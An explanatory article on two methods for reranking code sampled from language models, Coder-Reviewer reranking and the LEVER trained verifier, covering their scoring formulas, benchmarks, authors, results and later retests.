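# Coder-Reviewer reranking and LEVER: two ways of checking code written by language models

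## Choosing one program from many samples

A language model that writes a hundred programs for the same request has often written a correct one, but the user needs one program and usually has no way of telling which is correct. Coder-Reviewer reranking and LEVER are two methods for choosing among these programs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation*, measure how well the request can be predicted from each program. Ni, Iyer and colleagues (2023), in *LEVER*, run each program and train a second, much smaller model to judge whether it is correct, using the result. Both papers appeared at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, and Wen-tau Yih, a researcher at Meta, is a co-author of both.

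### The selection problem

A language model writes a program one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, which gives a single program. Sampling picks each token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs can give different programs. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens. The instruction (x) is the natural-language request and any code context that comes with it. A candidate (y) is a program sampled for that instruction.

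Suppose the instruction is "return the square of a number" and the model samples four Python candidates: `x * x`, `x ** 2`, `x * 2` and `x ^ 2`. The first two are correct. `x * 2` doubles the number, and `x ^ 2` is a bitwise operation that beginners mistake for a power. Given the input 3, the four return 9, 9, 6 and 1. A system that picks a candidate at random will be right half the time. Reranking scores all four and returns the one with the highest score.

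Execution accuracy is the share of problems for which the selected program gives the right result or passes all the tests. Oracle accuracy is the share of problems with at least one correct candidate. A selector that never made a mistake would get this score, so it is the highest execution accuracy any reranker can reach. The squaring problem counts towards oracle accuracy whichever program the selector picks, but it counts towards execution accuracy only if the selector picks `x * x` or `x ** 2`.

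A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k candidates is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex models, estimated it from n samples of which c are correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the probability that all k chosen samples are wrong. For the squaring example, pass@1 is 1/2, pass@2 is 5/6 and pass@3 is 1. Averaged over problems, pass@1 is the accuracy of a random pick, and pass@n, which uses all n samples, is oracle accuracy.

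A model can be much more likely to produce a correct program in many samples than in one. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, a version of Codex called Codex-S solved 37.7% with one sample, while 100 samples included a correct program for 77.5%. A perfect selector would have doubled the model's accuracy without changing the model. A stronger Codex model, code-davinci-002, later reached 47.0% with one sample and 92.1% with 100.

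That perfect selector runs the benchmark's own tests, so it can't be used where there are none. Chen and colleagues gave the example of an autocomplete tool, which should show only one suggestion and has no unit tests for the code it is about to suggest. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with a hundred. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, so at least one is more likely to be correct, but it also makes the typical sample worse, and selection has to make up for that.

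### Four kinds of evidence

When the correct answer isn't available, a selection method can use the model's own probabilities, agreement between candidates, tests that the model writes, or a model trained to judge candidates. Researchers had tried all of these by the end of 2022.

Ranking samples by the model's probabilities takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes them while it writes. The log-probability of a program, log p(y|x), is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. When Chen and colleagues picked the Codex-S sample with the highest average log-probability per token, they solved 44.5% of HumanEval, about a sixth of the way from the single-sample score to the oracle's. Picking by the plain sum could do slightly worse than picking at random. Every extra token lowers the sum, so it favours short programs, which is one of the problems Coder-Reviewer reranking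 is meant to fix.

Agreement relies instead on the idea that correct programs can be written in many ways but all return the same outputs. *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (Shi, Fried and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a method called MBR-Exec, named after the minimum Bayes risk rule from statistics. It runs every candidate on one or more test inputs and doesn't need the correct outputs. Each pair of candidates gets a loss of 1 if their outputs differ on any input, and 0 otherwise. A program that crashes counts as different from every other program, including others that crash. MBR-Exec then selects the candidate with the smallest total loss against all the others, and breaks ties by likelihood.

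In the squaring example, with the input 3, `x * x` and `x ** 2` each disagree with two other candidates, while `x * 2` and `x ^ 2` each disagree with three, so a correct program is chosen. With the input 2, `x * 2` also returns 4, so three candidates tie and the method chooses among them by likelihood. Shi and colleagues found that using several test inputs worked clearly better than using one on a set of basic Python problems, though three were no better than two.

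On Spider, a benchmark of database questions, MBR-Exec with 25 samples raised execution accuracy to 63.6%, from 48.5% for a single sample. Some of that gain probably comes from avoiding programs that raise errors rather than from agreement. In the same study, discarding every candidate that raised an error (executability filtering) and then choosing the most likely of the rest did better on Spider than MBR-Exec.

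Choosing by agreement has a weakness because the majority may be wrong. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Microsoft, adds a check by having the same model write tests. The prompt shows the function header with an empty body, followed by a comment about checking the function's correctness and the word `assert`. The model continues with an input and the output it expects. CodeT runs every candidate on every test, groups the candidates that pass exactly the same tests, and scores each group by multiplying the number of candidates in it by the number of tests they pass. In the paper's example, which also uses the squaring problem, two candidates that pass the same three tests score 6 and beat a lone candidate that passes four tests and scores 4. Any candidate in the winning group can be used as the answer.

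The CodeT experiments also give a rough estimate of how much the tests add. With code-davinci-002 on HumanEval, a random pick scored 47.0%, choosing from the largest group of candidates with matching outputs scored 55.1%, and CodeT scored 65.8%. With the weaker CodeGen model, grouping by outputs alone scored 27.3%, slightly below the 29.7% for a random pick, while CodeT reached 36.7%. CodeT assumes that wrong programs seldom agree by chance and that the model samples programs and tests independently. The second assumption seems weaker, since a model that misreads an instruction may well misread it again when it writes the tests. On competition problems, where perhaps one sample in about 1,000 was correct, if any was, CodeT raised accuracy only from 0.7% to 2.1%, against an oracle accuracy of 13.9%.

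*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) still uses CodeT as a baseline, with 100 rounds of test generation per problem on an extended version of HumanEval. The paper reduces this to 20 rounds on LiveCodeBench, whose problems are longer, because the tests take much more compute to generate.

A trained judge learns from examples what correct answers look like. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained one to check solutions to school math problems written in ordinary prose. They first trained a model briefly to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions for each training problem, and labelled each by whether its final answer was right. A second model, the verifier, learned from these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For a new problem, the system sampled 100 solutions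 and returned the one the verifier scored highest. With enough training data, this improved results about as much as the team would have expected from a model thirty times larger, but the verifier did not help when there was little data.

The labels are easy to produce but imperfect, because some solutions reach the right number by bad reasoning and are still labeled correct in the training set. Accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates per problem and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that a wider search turns up more false positives, which are wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. They also found that a large writer with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, which suggested to them that the verifier often relies on coarse cues and does not follow the argument closely. LEVER applies the same method to programs, but its verifier also uses the result of running each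 program.

Ni and colleagues use "verify" in a weaker sense than elsewhere in computer science, to mean assessing whether a program does what its author intended. They explicitly distinguish this from formal verification, which proves that a program meets a precise specification. A verifier in their sense gives an estimate, which may be wrong.

### Benchmarks and models

Zhang and colleagues tested Coder-Reviewer reranking on six benchmarks, and Ni and colleagues tested LEVER on four. Only Spider and the full version of MBPP appear in both papers.

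- HumanEval gives the model a Python function header and a description, and checks the function body with 7.7 tests per problem on average.
- MBPP stands for Mostly Basic Programming Problems. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, collected its 974 short Python problems from crowdworkers, with three tests each; 500 of them form the test set.
- The sanitised version of MBPP keeps the problems that the same researchers checked and edited by hand, because some of the originals were vague or had odd tests. They counted 426; Zhang and colleagues count 427.
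- *DS-1000* (2022) contains a thousand realistic data-science problems for seven Python libraries. Coder-Reviewer uses only the plotting subset, 155 questions about the Matplotlib library.
- NL2Bash pairs English sentences with commands for the Linux command line. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *NL2Bash*, gathered the commands from forums, tutorials and similar web pages. Because such commands are hard to run safely, later researchers score them by textual overlap with a reference command (the BLEU score), so results on NL2Bash are not execution accuracy.
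- Spider asks for queries in SQL, the standard database language. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Spider*, wrote 10,181 questions over 200 databases and kept the test databases separate from the training ones. A query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference query.
- WikiTableQuestions, from Pasupat and Liang (2015), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, has 22,033 questions about tables in Wikipedia. LEVER answers them by way of SQL.
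- GSM8K is the set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that Cobbe and colleagues built for their verifiers. In the LEVER experiments the model writes a Python program that computes the answer.

The candidate programs came from three families of models. Codex is OpenAI's GPT model with further training on public code from GitHub. The original Codex paper described versions of up to 12 billion parameters, but OpenAI never published the size of code-davinci-002, the strongest version in these experiments. *InCoder* (Fried, Aghajanyan and colleagues, 2022) can fill a gap in the middle of a program as well as write from left to right, though the Coder-Reviewer and LEVER papers use it only to write from left to right. Its largest version has about 6 billion parameters. *CodeGen* (2022) is Salesforce's open family of models, with up to 16.1 billion parameters.

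All of these models date from 2021 and 2022 and are far weaker than those in use in late 2026. Their scores show how much selection helped models that often failed on short exercises, and the gains may not be the same size for stronger models.

### The authors

Each paper has seven authors, and only Yih and Sida Wang, also at Meta, appear on both. Yih is listed fifth each time, and Wang is a contact author on both papers. Tianyi Zhang of Stanford University, the first author of the Coder-Reviewer paper, did the work as an intern at FAIR, Meta's AI research group. Ansong Ni of Yale University, the first author of LEVER, did most of his work on it during an internship at Meta. The methods are joint work, and nothing in the published record supports crediting either idea to Yih in particular.

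Members of both teams had already worked on related methods, models and datasets. Wang and Daniel Fried, another Coder-Reviewer author, had helped to write the MBR-Exec paper, whose method was one of the main baselines in the Coder-Reviewer experiments. Yih, Wang and Fried were co-authors of InCoder and DS-1000. Tao Yu, second author of the Coder-Reviewer paper, and Dragomir Radev, third author of LEVER, had worked on Spider, and LEVER's last author, Xi Victoria Lin, was the first author of NL2Bash.

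On his web page in December 2026, Yih described himself as a research scientist at FAIR, now part of Meta Superintelligence Labs, in Seattle, and an affiliate professor at the University of Washington. His earlier research was mostly on information retrieval, question answering and the factual accuracy of language models. He now works on groups of AI agents that carry out research, and on the memory they need to build on earlier attempts. He also studies how they can coordinate exploration, experiments and verification through a shared record of their work.

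## Coder-Reviewer reranking: how well a program predicts its instruction

### What goes wrong with the Coder score

The Coder score is the log-probability of a program given the instruction, log p(y|x). Because it is a sum over tokens, it favours short programs. Dividing it by the number of tokens (length normalisation) tends to overcorrect and favour long programs. In a repetitive program, each new line is easy to predict from the lines before it, which raises the average per token. Zhang and colleagues found both biases when they plotted the two scores against program length. Many of the short programs contained only a `return` or `pass` statement, and many of the long ones repeated the same code.

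With code-davinci-002 on the sanitised version of MBPP, accuracy under both scores fell as the number of candidates rose towards 50, even though more candidates should improve selection or at least not worsen it. This is probably because each extra sample is another chance to draw a degenerate program, a useless one that still scores well.

### The Reviewer score

Zhang and colleagues took their remedy from code review, in which a second programmer checks the first one's work. Their Reviewer is the same language model with a different prompt. For a Python function it works in three steps:

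1. The model reads the function header and the instruction, which sits in a docstring (the description inside a Python function), and samples candidate programs.
2. For each candidate, a new prompt reverses the order. The header and the candidate's code come first, then a comment asking for a docstring for that function, then the header again and the original instruction.
3. The model reads this prompt and assigns a probability to each token of the instruction, given everything before it. The sum of the logarithms is the Reviewer score, log p(x|y). The model writes no new text in this step.

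In the paper's example, the instruction asks for the decimal part of a number. A program that splits the number with `math.modf` and returns the fraction makes the words "decimal part" easier to predict, while an empty program does not. The reversed prompt also uses `f` as the function name instead of `get_decimal`, because the original name would hint at the instruction regardless of what the code did.

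For shell commands and database queries, the prompt contains three solved examples, with tags marking the instruction and the code. The Reviewer prompt puts the code before the instruction in both the examples and the new problem, so the method needs no extra training and carries over easily to other programming languages.

Coder-Reviewer reranking returns the candidate with the highest sum of the two scores:

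score(y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x|y)

The length-normalised version divides each term by the number of tokens it covers:

score(y) = log p(y|x) / |y| + log p(x|y) / |x|

Here |y| is the length of the program and |x| the length of the instruction. Dividing by |x| puts the Reviewer score on the same scale as the normalised Coder score. It doesn't change how the Reviewer score alone ranks the candidates, because the instruction is the same for all of them.

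The following table uses invented numbers to show why the sum can succeed where each part fails.

| Candidate | Coder score | Reviewer score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | −12 | −9 | −21 |
| Bare `return` | −4 | −22 | −26 |
| Comment copying the instruction | −20 | −3 | −23 |

The bare `return` ranks first on the Coder score because it is short and common, but it contains nothing specific to the task. The comment ranks first on the Reviewer score because it repeats the instruction, which makes the instruction easy to predict. The correct program ranks second on both scores and first on their sum.

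Zhang and colleagues checked for these biases by adding three bad programs to the samples for each problem in the sanitised MBPP. The first contained only a `return` statement, the second printed the numbers from 1 to 50 on separate lines, and the third contained only a comment repeating the instruction. The Coder score tended to rank the first too high, the normalised Coder score the second, and the Reviewer score the third. Combining the scores reduced all three biases.

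### The link to mutual information

The sum also has a justification from information theory. The pointwise mutual information of an instruction and a program, log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))], measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. Jiwei Li and colleagues had proposed a weighted version in 2016 to make dialogue systems give less generic replies. For code, it ranks candidates by

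log p(y|x) − a log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability of the program without any instruction, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The second term penalises programs that are likely whatever the user asked for, such as a bare `return`. By Bayes' rule, log p(y) equals log p(y|x) + log p(x) − log p(x|y), and substituting this gives

log p(y|x) − a log p(y) = (1 − a) log p(y|x) + a log p(x|y) − a log p(x)

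The last term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. With a = 0.5, the other two terms add up to half the Coder-Reviewer score, so both give the same ranking.

This equivalence holds only if all the probabilities come from one joint distribution over instructions and programs. When a language model is given two different prompts, this may not be true, because the probabilities it assigns to programs given instructions don't have to be consistent with those it assigns to instructions given programs. The derivation is a good reason to try the score, but it doesn't prove that the two forms will select the same programs in practice.

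Zhang and colleagues tried the other form directly, estimating p(y) by deleting the docstring and measuring the probability of the code under the bare function header. With code-davinci-002 and length normalisation, this scored 50.7% on HumanEval, against 62.5% for Coder-Reviewer, and 62.4% on the sanitised MBPP, against 61.6%. Length normalisation breaks the equivalence between the two forms because it divides the terms by different lengths, so the raw scores are a fairer comparison. Without normalisation, this form scored 1.4 points lower than Coder-Reviewer on both benchmarks.

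Tuning the weight a between 0.1 and 0.9 usually improved accuracy by less than one point over a = 0.5, though a few combinations of model and benchmark gained clearly more. The main results all use 0.5 because most of the benchmarks had no separate validation data for choosing a weight.

### The original experiments

The experiments covered six benchmarks and eight models: three versions of Codex, two of InCoder and three of CodeGen. For each problem, the team sampled 125 candidates at temperature 0.4. They then drew 25 of these at random, reranked them, and averaged the accuracy over 50 such draws to reduce noise.

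Before any ranking, they applied three filters against degenerate programs:

- They discarded empty programs and, for function-writing tasks, those with only a `return` or `pass` statement.
- They discarded programs that a standard compression tool could shrink to less than a quarter of their size, which is a sign of heavy repetition.
- In Python code, they removed comments and docstrings, blanked out printed messages and gave functions a standard name, so that a program could not score well by copying words from the instruction.

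The baselines used the same filters, so the gains don't come only from removing obviously bad programs. The filters helped the raw Coder score most. Without them, its accuracy on HumanEval with code-davinci-002 fell from 45.1% to 38.1%, while normalised Coder-Reviewer lost only one percentage point.

All methods in the main comparison also used executability filtering, which discards candidates that raise an error when run. Coder-Reviewer can work without running any code, but its best-known results used this filter. The table gives the results for code-davinci-002. "Best" means the better of the raw and normalised versions. The NL2Bash row shows BLEU scores instead of accuracy.

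| Benchmark | Random pick | Best Coder | Reviewer alone | Best Coder-Reviewer | MBR-Exec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plotting | 57.6 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 60.9 |
| HumanEval | 49.2 | 60.2 | 61.2 | 62.5 | 50.5 |
| MBPP, sanitised | 58.8 | 60.5 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| MBPP | 58.1 | 60.7 | 66.9 | 66.4 | 63.0 |
| NL2Bash | 60.0 | 61.3 | 63.3 | 63.7 | 57.4 |
| Spider | 65.2 | 74.1 | 67.5 | 74.5 | 75.2 |

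The gain over the best Coder score ranged from 8.6 points on plotting to 0.4 on Spider. Across all eight models, Coder-Reviewer improved on the Coder score in 43 of 48 model-benchmark pairs. The five losses, of up to 2.9 points, were all with CodeGen models, three of them with the largest one. Zhang and colleagues suspected that CodeGen's training had left it less able to estimate the probability of an instruction from this kind of prompt.

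The count of 43 gains comes from comparing the better version of each method, raw or normalised, which a user couldn't identify in advance without labelled data. Fixing the version beforehand changes the count only a little, to 42 with raw scores and 39 with normalised scores. Accuracy can depend much more on the version. On plotting, code-davinci-002 reached 68.0% with the normalised score and 58.3% with the raw one, while on sanitised MBPP the raw score was better.

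That 58.3% is puzzling because the raw score reached 63.0% on the same problems without executability filtering. For the larger InCoder model, the filter cut accuracy from 33.7% to 16.4%. A program that crashes can't be correct, so discarding such programs should never lower accuracy. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the drop, and it makes the raw plotting results hard to trust.

The paper's headline gain of up to 17 points matches the result for the smaller InCoder model on plotting, where accuracy rose from 11.0% with the Coder score alone to 27.9% with the two scores combined. This gain overstates the benefit of combining the scores, because the Coder score did worse than a random pick (13.4%) and the Reviewer score alone reached 30.3%. The Reviewer score alone also beat both combined versions on plotting for five of the eight models.

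Whether Coder-Reviewer beat MBR-Exec, which chooses by agreement between outputs, depended on the benchmark. A version of Coder-Reviewer was the best method in 62.5% of all pairs and MBR-Exec in about 21%. MBR-Exec did badly on HumanEval, where it could use only the first test case in the docstring, and on plotting, where it had to compare images pixel by pixel. It was strongest with the open models on the two versions of MBPP. With the largest CodeGen model on the sanitised version, it scored 53.5%, compared with 47.4% for Coder-Reviewer.

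With 100 candidates from code-davinci-002, Coder-Reviewer scored 66.9% on HumanEval, just above CodeT's 65.8%. On the sanitised MBPP, CodeT scored higher, at 67.7% to Coder-Reviewer's 64.7%. The comparison is inexact because Coder-Reviewer filtered its candidates with a test case from the benchmark, while CodeT used only tests it had generated.

### Retests on later models

Later researchers have used Coder-Reviewer mainly as a baseline for their own methods. Their results are less favourable than the original paper's, though they also changed the models, the prompts and the sampling temperature.

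To, Nguyen and Bui (2023) compared Coder-Reviewer reranking with their own method, SRank, in *Functional Overlap Reranking for Neural Code Generation*. SRank runs all the candidate programs on model-generated inputs and groups those with identical outputs. It then measures how much the groups agree with each other. Suppose that on four inputs one group returns 10, 20, 30, 40, a second returns 11, 20, 30, 40 and a third returns 10, 20, 30, 41. The first group shares three outputs with each of the others, for a total of six. The second and third share only two with each other, so each totals five. The first group therefore looks the most representative. SRank also gives more weight to agreement with groups that contain many programs and pass many generated tests.

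The test sampled 100 candidate programs per problem at temperature 0.8. On HumanEval, Coder-Reviewer scored 38.7% with StarCoder and 49.4% with the 15-billion-parameter WizardCoder. This was slightly worse than greedy decoding, which involves no sampling and scored 39.6% and 50.6%. With CodeGen2.5-Instruct, however, Coder-Reviewer raised accuracy from 28.1% to 45.6%, and on the sanitised MBPP it beat greedy decoding for all three models. SRank did better than Coder-Reviewer for all three models on both benchmarks, but it used the results of running the programs.

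The two kinds of evidence can also be combined. When To and colleagues used normalised Coder-Reviewer scores to weight the groups in SRank, accuracy rose from 62.7% to 63.3% on HumanEval and from 59.4% to 61.4% on the sanitised MBPP. With Claude 3 Opus, a much stronger model, SRank reached 79.2% on HumanEval, compared with 78.1% for greedy decoding. SRank had little to choose between because the model's samples were so similar.

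*Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation* (Cao, Apel and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) reports a broader retest. Its method, CodeRSA, is named after the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a listener works out what a speaker means partly by considering what else the speaker could have said. For each candidate program, the model writes a new instruction describing what the program does. CodeRSA then compares the candidates in pairs. For candidates A and B, it measures how much A's log-probability falls when B's description replaces the original instruction, and how much B's falls when A's description replaces it. The candidate with the larger drop wins. The final score combines the share of comparisons a candidate wins with its average log-probability under all the instructions.

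Cao and colleagues used four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, sampled ten candidates per problem at temperature 1.2, and chose among them without running them. The benchmarks were HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have much stricter tests than the originals, and the harder BigCodeBench. Coder-Reviewer beat the Coder score in nine of the twelve settings, by between 0.2 and 4.3 points, tied in one and lost in two. One loss was negligible, but with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder on MBPP+, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 69.6%, below the 74.3% for a random pick. CodeRSA beat Coder-Reviewer in all twelve settings.

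The sum can still favor a wrong program. In one of the paper's examples, the instruction asked for the product of the first even and first odd number in a list. Coder-Reviewer selected a program that ignores the list and just multiplies two input numbers named `even` and `odd`.

| Candidate | Coder score | Reviewer score (by subtraction) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies two given numbers (wrong) | −23.06 | −46.87 | −69.93 |
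| Searches the list (correct) | −36.67 | −36.18 | −72.85 |

The correct program's Reviewer score was almost 11 points higher than the wrong program's, but its Coder score was almost 14 points lower. The Reviewer score therefore didn't outweigh the Coder score's bias towards generic programs. In this case, raising the Reviewer's weight from 0.5 to 0.57 would have reversed the choice.

The Reviewer requires a second pass through the model for every candidate. On one GPU, with a 7-billion-parameter model, scoring took 0.42 seconds per problem for Coder-Reviewer and 0.22 for the Coder score alone, not counting the time to generate the candidates. CodeRSA took 3.16 seconds, and its computation grows with the square of the number of candidates. When Cao and colleagues used Coder-Reviewer to pick the best five candidates and applied CodeRSA only to those, the time fell to 1.24 seconds. In the four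 settings they tried, accuracy stayed within half a point of what CodeRSA achieved on all the candidates, or rose slightly. Coder-Reviewer may still be useful as a fast first filter when a slower method makes the final choice.

The weakest results come from Verilog, which is used to describe digital circuits and is rarer in training data. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested several selection methods on it. Coder-Reviewer could run on only six of the nine models, because the three commercial ones don't provide token probabilities. It averaged 35.4% on the VerilogEval-v2 benchmark, against 35.5% for the normalised Coder score, and both averaged 39.9% on ResBench. Greedy decoding on the same six models averaged about 41.8% on VerilogEval-v2 and about 45.5% on ResBench, and it beat Coder-Reviewer in 11 of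 the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

Yang and colleagues blame the difference between Verilog and the languages that dominate training data, which they say makes the models' probabilities unreliable. Unreliable probabilities would affect both the Coder and Reviewer scores. The high sampling temperature of 1.0 probably contributed too.

Yang and colleagues' own method uses test results and a trained judge instead of token probabilities. It generates testbenches, which are programs that feed inputs to a circuit and check its outputs. The judge is a 4-billion-parameter model trained to classify a candidate as correct or incorrect from the instruction and the code alone. A weighted sum of the two scores raised average accuracy on VerilogEval-v2 across all nine models from 54.0% with greedy decoding to 65.1%, against an oracle accuracy of 71.3%. When the judge was also given the test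 results, accuracy dropped to 60.6%, because it tended to follow them even when they were wrong. It had not been trained to use test results, so a judge with that training might do better.

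## LEVER: a verifier trained on execution results

LEVER, short for "learning to verify", uses a verifier that Ni and colleagues trained for the task, unlike the Verilog judge, which had no such training. The verifier reads the instruction, the code and the execution result together.

A wrong program's output often looks wrong even when the program runs without errors. If a question starts with "how many", a query that returns a list of names can't be right, and an average age of 4,000 is implausible. Executability filtering misses these cases because the programs run without errors, and voting on outputs catches them only when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. A verifier can learn from examples which types, ranges and values suit which questions.

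### From candidates to a score

LEVER selects a program in five steps:

1. A large code model, the generator, reads the instruction after a few solved examples and samples 50 or 100 candidates.
2. LEVER removes duplicates. On Spider's training questions only about 31% of Codex's samples were distinct, compared with 90% on GSM8K.
3. It runs each remaining candidate. The execution result is the returned table for SQL, the value of a variable named `answer` for GSM8K, and the type and value of whatever the function returns for MBPP. If a candidate crashes or runs out of time, the error message becomes its result.
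4. The verifier reads the instruction, the code and the result as one piece of text and estimates the probability that the candidate is correct.
5. LEVER multiplies this estimate by the generator's own probability for the candidate, then adds up the products of all candidates that gave the same result.

As a formula, the score of a candidate y is

score(y) = Σ p(y′|x) · p(correct | x, y′, E(y′))

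Here E(y) is the execution result of y, and the sum runs over every distinct candidate y′ with E(y′) = E(y). All candidates with the same result therefore get the same score, and LEVER picks one at random from the group with the highest score. For GSM8K and MBPP, LEVER normalises the generation probability by length, because Python programs vary more in length than SQL queries.

The paper illustrates the calculation with a question about how many students in a class are between 20 and 30 years old.

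| Candidate | Result | Generation probability | Verifier's estimate | Product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the students' names | John, … | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Counts the names | 5 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Counts the rows | 5 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Uses a column that doesn't exist | Error | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The query that lists names is the most likely, so choosing by likelihood alone would return it. The verifier gives it a low estimate because names don't answer a "how many" question. The two counting queries have a combined score of 0.35, so the answer is 5. Adding up the generation probabilities without the verifier would also have favoured 5, but only by 0.40 to 0.35.

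The verifier is a fine-tuned version of T5 or RoBERTa, two language models from 2019. T5 learns to write "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" is its estimate that the program is correct. RoBERTa gets an extra output layer for the same purpose. Ni and colleagues say the verifier is about 0.5% of the generator's size, which can only be a rough figure for code-davinci-002. A larger verifier helped little. On Spider's development set, a 3-billion-parameter T5 scored 83.1%, compared with 82.0% for the much smaller T5-base.

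### Training without reference programs

To create training data, LEVER samples candidate programs for each training problem, runs them, and compares each result with the known answer. Programs whose results match are labeled as positive examples, and the rest as negative. For MBPP, the results must match on all three tests.

This procedure needs the right answer to each problem but not a program that computes it. GSM8K, for example, comes with answers and written solutions but no code. Where a dataset includes reference programs, LEVER adds them as extra positive examples, but leaving them out lowered the score by at most 1.1 points. The labels have the same flaw as those of Cobbe and colleagues, since a wrong program can produce the right answer by luck.

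For a problem x with a set S of distinct candidates, the training loss is

loss(x) = −(1/|S|) Σ log p(vᵢ | x, yᵢ, E(yᵢ))

where vᵢ is 1 if candidate yᵢ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The loss is small when the verifier gives high probability to the true labels. Dividing by |S|, the number of candidates, gives every problem equal weight. Without this step, a problem with 90 distinct candidates would count 45 times as much as a problem with two.

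### Results with Codex

The main baseline discards programs that fail to execute, then picks the most likely of the rest. The table shows execution accuracy with code-davinci-002, on the development set for Spider and on the test sets for the other datasets.

| Benchmark | Greedy decoding | Filtering plus likelihood | LEVER | Gain over filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 75.3 | 77.3 | 81.9 | 4.6 |
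| WikiTableQuestions | 53.0 | 54.9 | 65.8 | 10.9 |
| GSM8K | 67.2 | 72.6 | 84.5 | 11.9 |
| MBPP | 62.0 | 60.2 | 68.9 | 8.7 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 4.6 to 10.9 points, which leaves out the 11.9-point gain on GSM8K. All four LEVER scores were the best published at the time, by 1.2 to 2.0 points.

Part of the GSM8K gain comes from the choice of baseline. An earlier system that also had Codex write programs, and then took a vote on their answers, had already reached 80.0%, which is 4.5 points below LEVER. LEVER's lead over voting was larger on WikiTableQuestions. Under that benchmark's official scoring, which is stricter than the scoring in the table, filtering plus voting reached 53.6% and LEVER reached 62.9%.

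On MBPP, LEVER scored 75.4% on the development set but 68.9% on the test set. Greedy decoding did about equally well on both sets, so the test problems don't seem to be harder. The gap more likely arose because the development set has only 90 problems and Ni and colleagues also used it to choose the verifier model, which tends to inflate the score. The verifier had 378 training problems, so it may also have generalised less well than the verifiers for the other datasets.

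Coder-Reviewer reranking, which needs no training data, came close to LEVER on this benchmark, where the Reviewer score alone reached 66.9%. On Spider, LEVER scored 81.9% and Coder-Reviewer 74.5%, but some of this larger difference probably comes from the prompts, since greedy decoding alone scored 75.3% in the LEVER experiments.

LEVER also helped the weaker generators. On Spider, InCoder improved from 41.2% with filtering plus likelihood to 54.1% with LEVER, and CodeGen improved from 37.7% to 51.0%. On GSM8K, both models still scored low, at 11.9% and 22.1%.

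### Where the gain comes from

Ni and colleagues measured the benefit of the execution results by training verifiers on only the instruction and the code. With Codex, accuracy fell by 6.6 points on WikiTableQuestions, 5.6 on MBPP, 3.0 on Spider and 1.2 on GSM8K. The drop was largest on the two benchmarks where Codex's programs crashed most often, so error messages probably account for much of that benefit.

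The GSM8K figure means that most of LEVER's gain there didn't depend on giving the verifier the execution results. A verifier given only the question and the program kept about 11 of the 12 points, although LEVER still used the results to group the candidates. The results mattered more with the weaker generators. Without them, CodeGen's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 22.1% to 13.4%, and InCoder's from 11.9% to 5.6%.

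Adding up the scores of candidates with the same result helped on the Python benchmarks but did little for SQL. It raised CodeGen from 18.3% to 22.1% on GSM8K but lowered both InCoder and CodeGen by 0.6 points on Spider. Ni and colleagues suggest that wrong SQL queries often return the same trivial result, such as 0 or an empty table. Many such queries, each with a low score, can together outweigh a correct one.

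The verifier needs few training problems. With only 250, LEVER improved on filtering plus likelihood by 1.7 to 10.0 points, depending on the benchmark and the generator. Fine-tuning a model to write the queries itself took far more data, so judging a query seems easier to learn than writing one. With 500 Spider examples, InCoder or CodeGen with a T5-base verifier beat a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter T5 by about 7 points.

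The number of candidates sampled per training problem hardly affected LEVER's accuracy, but cutting the number available at selection from 50 to 10 lowered it by 1.8 points on Spider and 5.2 on WikiTableQuestions. The drop is partly because a smaller set is less likely to contain a correct program.

A further analysis shows why LEVER multiplies the two probabilities instead of relying on the verifier alone. Ni and colleagues ranked all the sampled programs by the verifier's estimate, by the generation probability and by the product of the two. They then removed more and more of the lowest-ranked programs and checked what share of the rest was correct. The verifier was better than the generator at ranking obvious mistakes low. Among the programs near the top, however, its ranking was poor on three of the four benchmarks, and the generator's was usually better. The top programs tend to look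 alike and return similar results, which may make them hard for a small verifier to distinguish. The product gave the best ranking on all four benchmarks.

### Where LEVER fails

LEVER failed most often because none of the candidates was correct. On WikiTableQuestions, again under the official scoring, oracle accuracy with Codex was 74.6% and LEVER reached 62.9%, so about two thirds of its errors were on questions that no selector could have got right.

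The next most common reason was a wrong result of the same type and in the same range as the right one. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which county comes first when counties are ranked by median family income. The correct query sorts from highest to lowest and returns Sanders, while a wrong query sorts from lowest to highest and returns Jefferson. Both results are county names, so neither looks suspicious. LEVER chose the wrong query, even though the mistake is visible in the code, which lacks the keyword for descending order.

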